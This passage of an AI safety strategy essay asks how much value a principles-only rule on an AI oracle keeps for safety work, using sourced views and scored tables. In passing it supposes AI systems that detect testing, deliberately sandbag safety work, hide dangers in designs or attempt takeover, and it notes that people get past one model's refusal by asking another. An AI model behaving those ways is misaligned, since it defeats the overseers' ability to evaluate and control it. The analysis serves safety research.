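bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The judge never sees the rest of the recipe, but the rival has to see all of it. The proof assumes that both AIs are unlimited in ability and that at least one is honest, and each step has to be plainly right or wrong. A step in a circuit is, but "warm gently until the cells look healthy" isn't. For a laboratory method, the checkers would have to be people who carry it out, with the risk of leaks that comes with any vetted group.

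If all three answers are no, readers should treat the principle as an unconfirmed suggestion and act on it only in ways they can undo. A town might try phosphate at one small treatment works and stop if the lead level rises. Releasing a new virus into the wild on the same evidence would be reckless, even if the oracle says it will only infect mosquitoes, because nobody could undo the release.

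## Which uses matter most for safety, and how they fare

An optimist might hope that a principles-only rule would restrict an oracle's usefulness least where safety is at stake. People would lose the recipe for a cheaper solar panel but keep most of what the oracle could tell them about surviving advanced AI. Whether the optimist is right depends on what people would need to survive it, and there are at least five views on that.

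### Five views of what safety requires

Some argue that people must solve alignment before they can safely rely on AI for anything important. Joe Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues as a recent example in *AI for AI safety* (2025), though he disagrees with them. If they are right, an answer that helps alignment research matters far more than one that provides a new vaccine.

Yudkowsky thinks aligning one system isn't enough, because somebody else may build an unaligned one a few months later. *AGI Ruin* therefore calls for a *pivotal act*, a single very large action that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI companies use for training. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it gives a rough idea of how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act.

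Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives a gentler example. A limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed. In six months, the copies would do 250,000 researcher-years of work. The entry says that curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't count as pivotal, because they would leave the alignment problem unchanged.

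An oracle can't burn chips or scan brains, so it could contribute to a pivotal act only by telling people how to carry it out. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* uses the example of an AI that builds its own nanotechnology. Instructions for building such an AI would be entirely a recipe, and the rule would withhold nearly all of it. For anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view, the most important use of an oracle is therefore not among the six people usually hope for, and it fares worse than any of them.

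Carlsmith doubts that safety requires any single dramatic act. He would use AI to strengthen three things: people's ability to develop new AI safely, their ability to judge how risky it is, and their ability to hold back when necessary. He suggests that a very large number of small improvements, by many different people, could add up to a pivotal act. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and each of twenty independent safeguards removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the risk falls to

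0.5 × 0.9²⁰ = 6%.

A commenter in *Pivotal acts means something specific* similarly objects that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Yudkowsky answers that small measures leave some other developer free to destroy the world six months later. This means the safeguards in the calculation aren't independent, since one reckless developer could get past all twenty at once.

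A fourth view, defensive acceleration, favours speeding up inventions that are more useful for protecting than for attacking and that don't concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for it in *d/acc*. His examples include clean indoor air, secure software and vaccines that anyone can inspect. According to 80,000 Hours, Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit, considers defensive acceleration one of today's most important ideas.

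The fifth view is that people mainly need to make better decisions together. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends AI that forecasts, checks facts, negotiates, and verifies that countries comply with treaties. Forethought also recommends automating alignment research and watching for dangerous germs, so the five views overlap and differ mostly in what their holders would do first.

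### Six uses under five views

The next table combines these views with the shares retained under a blanket rule. All the ratings are the author's judgement, based on the cases already described. Importance runs from 0 (no direct importance) to 3 (central).

| Use | Retained share | Main reason | Can readers still check the answer? | Solving alignment | Pivotal act | Many safeguards | Defensive technology | Better decisions |
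|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | High | Specialists can often rebuild the rest from the idea | Yes, if a program checks the full proof | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Alignment research | Middling | High for failures that people can measure, low for others | Only if they can measure the failure | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategic and policy advice | High | Forecasts, rankings and diagnoses need few details | Dated forecasts yes, diagnoses hardly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
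| Cures for disease | Low | Most of the value is in the molecule | Slowly, and a failure proves little | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean energy | Low | Engineers know the main principles but lack techniques | Yes, if a theory makes predictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defences | Middling | High for many software flaws, low for new diseases | Quickly in software, often too late in an outbreak | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

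Alignment research gets only 2 under "Pivotal act" because it is needed to align the AI that performs the act but isn't the act itself. Mathematics gets 2 under "Defensive technology" because Buterin relies heavily on zero-knowledge proofs, for example to let people share health data without revealing whose it is. Clean energy gets 1 there because he values solar panels and batteries for helping people cope when central supplies fail.

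Cures and clean energy get 0 under "Many safeguards". Carlsmith thinks a healthier and richer society would probably handle AI better, but that the effect is too diffuse for safety work to aim at. Some people doubt that even a full answer would do much for cancer. Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* introduces the physician Emilia Javorsky, who argues that the promised cure does not withstand scrutiny. If she is right, the rule removes a large share of the benefit, but the benefit was small to begin with.

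The rating for advice under "Pivotal act" could be too low. A commenter in *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* argues that durably changing a great many people's minds would be enough to count as a pivotal act. But in the commenter's example, people change their minds after an AI tries and fails to take over the world, killing thousands of people or more. A paragraph of advice from an oracle would probably persuade fewer governments than a disaster like that.

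### Ranking the uses with different weights

Someone who is unsure which view is right can give each a weight. An engineer at an AI company who mostly fears the AI itself might give 40% to solving alignment, 20% each to a pivotal act and to many safeguards, and 10% each to defensive technology and better decisions. For her, the importance of alignment research is

0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.4.

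A public health official who mostly fears people with dangerous tools might give 50% to defensive technology, 30% to better decisions, 10% each to many safeguards and to solving alignment, and nothing to a pivotal act.

| Use | Engineer | Health official |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 2.4 (1st) | 1.4 (4th) |
| Strategic and policy advice | 1.4 (2nd) | 1.7 (2nd) |
| Mathematics and algorithms | 0.9 (3rd) | 1.5 (3rd) |
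| Defences | 0.8 (4th) | 2.0 (1st) |
| Cures for disease | 0.1 (5th=) | 0.5 (5th=) |
| Clean energy | 0.1 (5th=) | 0.5 (5th=) |

The two people's lists differ only in that alignment research and defences swap places. Whichever of the two comes first retains only a middling share. Advice comes second on both lists and keeps a high share, which is encouraging for the rule. But the most important use doesn't lose the least on either list, contrary to the optimist's hope.

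The ratings do support the weaker claim that uses that matter more for safety fare better on average. If "high" means 80%, "middling" 50% and "low" 20%, the plain average for the six uses is 50%. Weighting each use by its importance for safety raises the average to 61% for the engineer and 59% for the official. Nearly all of the rise comes from giving less weight to cures and clean energy, which lose the most and matter the least for safety.

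A targeted rule reverses this result, and the uses that matter most for safety then lose more than the rest. Solar panels, policy advice and nearly all drugs would lose almost nothing, while defences would still lose the details that attackers want. Alignment research would also lose some details if the operator counted methods that make AI more capable as hazardous. If the shares for advice, cures and energy are set to 100% and the others stay the same, the plain average is 80%, but the weighted average is 69% for the engineer and 74% for the official.

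The averages depend heavily on how the operator classifies alignment research. If alignment research lost nothing, the plain average would be 88%, the engineer's 90% and the official's 83%. The official would still have reason to complain, but the engineer would not.

### The case that safety needs understanding

The best reason to expect an oracle to remain useful for safety under the rule is that people seem to lack understanding more than devices. Yudkowsky's textbook from the future and Bob's shortage of good theorems both support this. Forethought divides the work of getting through a dangerous period into three steps: identifying the problems and the strategies that might solve them, agreeing on a strategy, and carrying it out. An oracle could help a great deal with the first two without giving a recipe.

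Understanding alone can also prevent a disaster. Suppose a company is about to release a system that has passed all its safety tests, and an oracle says, "Your tests can't distinguish an honest system from one that knows you are testing it." The company can cancel the release immediately, without any further details.

But *AGI Ruin* also contains the best objection to this. Suppose researchers learn to read a system's thoughts and discover that it is planning to kill everyone. They can refuse to run it, but they haven't learned how to build a more powerful system without such a plan, and a rival may run its own system anyway. With an insight of this kind, people know when to stop, but they also need a method if the danger passes only when somebody has built a safe system. It is hard to know whether that method would be one of Yudkowsky's simple ideas or ten thousand lines of careful engineering.

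The argument from understanding is strongest for people who have time to think. It works well for the engineer if her company can wait and her rivals will too, so in her case it depends on the coordination that Forethought hopes AI will help with.

### The case that protection consists of specifics

Buterin imagines a new pandemic in 2042. Laboratories sequenced the virus yesterday, and an update already lets people's pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing unusual, because filters and ventilation already clean indoor air. When a tester beeps, many put on a mask, and those who test positive stay at home. Two months later the disease is gone.

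A blanket rule would withhold the sequence, the software update and the vaccine instructions. It would leave the advice to filter the air, wear a mask near the virus and stay at home when infected. Buterin credits the victory to these precautions and not to the vaccine, but the advice on masks still depends on the sequence, because people need testers to know when the virus is near and the testers need the sequence to detect it.

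The following figures are invented, but they show how much can depend on this one detail. Say that with clean air, each infected person infects 1.4 others on average. If 60% of people follow the advice and each of them passes on half as many infections, the number falls to

1.4 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.98,

and the outbreak slowly dies out. Without the update, people don't know when to put on a mask or stay at home, so the number stays at 1.4. After ten rounds of infection, there are about 29 new cases for each original one instead of 0.8. The precautions are the same in both cases, but they only work if people know when to take them.

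Slowing down AI also requires specifics. Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if he were convinced that liability rules weren't enough. One of his ideas is to put a chip in industrial AI hardware that lets it keep running only if three international bodies sign a permission each week. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so nobody could exempt particular devices. An oracle could suggest all this under the rule, but somebody would still have to design a chip that a government with good engineers can't bypass.

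Delay matters more here too. The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that advanced AI may be only about three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, which leaves too little time to build good defences. Forethought points out that even a small speed-up could bring a protective technology into use before the danger it is meant to stop. If a danger is three years away and a defence takes one year to build from a full answer but four from a principle, the retained share is zero, even if the builders were certain to succeed eventually.

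The argument from specifics is convincing for new diseases and for anything with a deadline. It is weaker for broad measures such as cleaner air, whose details are mostly public. Still, it gives some reason to think "middling" is too generous a rating for defences. If the rating were "low", the official's weighted average under a blanket rule would fall from 59% to 51%, and the plain average from 50% to 45%.

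### Letting others supply the details

A defender of the rule can reply that human experts or a weaker AI could supply the details instead of the oracle. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are good enough to improve safeguards radically but still have no way to take power from humanity. A system in that range seems ideal for the job, though Carlsmith isn't writing about oracles. The oracle would state the principle, and the weaker AI would search for the faulty line of code or design the test for the virus. AI agents can already do some work of this kind, at least when a program can score the result.

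Carlsmith admits that the sweet spot may be very narrow or may not exist. He also worries that people won't be able to judge whether an AI has done good safety work, and that a power-seeking AI might deliberately do such work badly while doing other work well. These problems would be worst for alignment failures that nobody can measure, which are also the ones where a principle most needs completing.

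Even if the weaker AI works perfectly, it can also turn dangerous principles into results. Suppose that, without help, 60% of medical research groups and 5% of would-be attackers can turn a principle into a result. The rule then stops 40% of the groups and 95% of the attackers. If everyone has an AI assistant that raises the two success rates to 95% and 80%, the rule stops only 5% of the groups, but it also stops only 20% of the attackers. If ten attackers try independently, the assistant raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 40% to almost 100%.

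Any argument that the rule does little to hinder defenders therefore also implies that it does little to stop attackers. Some differences would remain, since an attacker may have no laboratory and a vaccine has to go through trials that a weapon doesn't, but they mostly disappear in software.

If the operator gives the good assistants only to defenders, safety depends on checking who gets one. The operator could use the same checks to decide who gets the oracle's full answer, which would save the defenders the work of completion. The restriction also may not last. *AGI Ruin* predicts that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be too, and weaker systems presumably spread faster. As the saponin question showed, people can already get around one model's refusal by asking another.

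A better reason to let somebody else fill in the details is that a dishonest oracle can hide less in a principle than in a design, as in the bulldozer example. This could justify a principles-only rule even if every attacker had a good assistant. But an operator who adopts the rule to guard against a dishonest oracle shouldn't also count on it to stop poisoners.

### Choosing a use because it survives

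Forethought guesses that uses of an oracle that help safety only indirectly deserve a lower priority. Its example is AI that improves crop yields, which might reduce hunger, which might prevent a war, which might have led to a worse disaster. An operator with a principles-only oracle may be tempted to use similar reasoning to decide that whatever the oracle does well, such as pure mathematics, is what matters. The operator could count a theorem about prime numbers as safety work because mathematics helps computer science, which helps alignment research, which helps prevent a catastrophe. Each of these links is true, but the same method could make almost anything relevant.

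Arbital defines pivotal acts narrowly to prevent this kind of argument. It warns researchers to be suspicious when what they want to do would only add to a big pool of good things with many other contributors. It describes people who apply for grants to prevent AI from wiping out humanity and then write about unemployed truck drivers, because they know they can finish that paper. The rule would create a similar temptation, since the easiest questions to justify would be the ones the oracle is allowed to answer well.

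One precaution is to rank the uses by importance before estimating any retained shares, preferably with different people doing each job. Yudkowsky also recommends that anyone who proposes a restricted AI say exactly how they would use it to save the world. He expects the attempt will often reveal that the plan isn't very safe or isn't very useful. Another precaution is for an operator to imagine that the rule no longer applies and the oracle will answer one question in full. If she would no longer ask about prime numbers, she was probably asking because the rule allowed it.

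The ratings for mathematics in the table above may contain this error, since most of them rest on indirect benefits such as better privacy or more secure code. If mathematics had no importance under any view, the weighted average under a blanket rule would fall from 61% to just under 58% for the engineer and from 59% to 53% for the official. For the official, that would remove more than half of the advantage safety-relevant uses seemed to have over the plain average of 50%.
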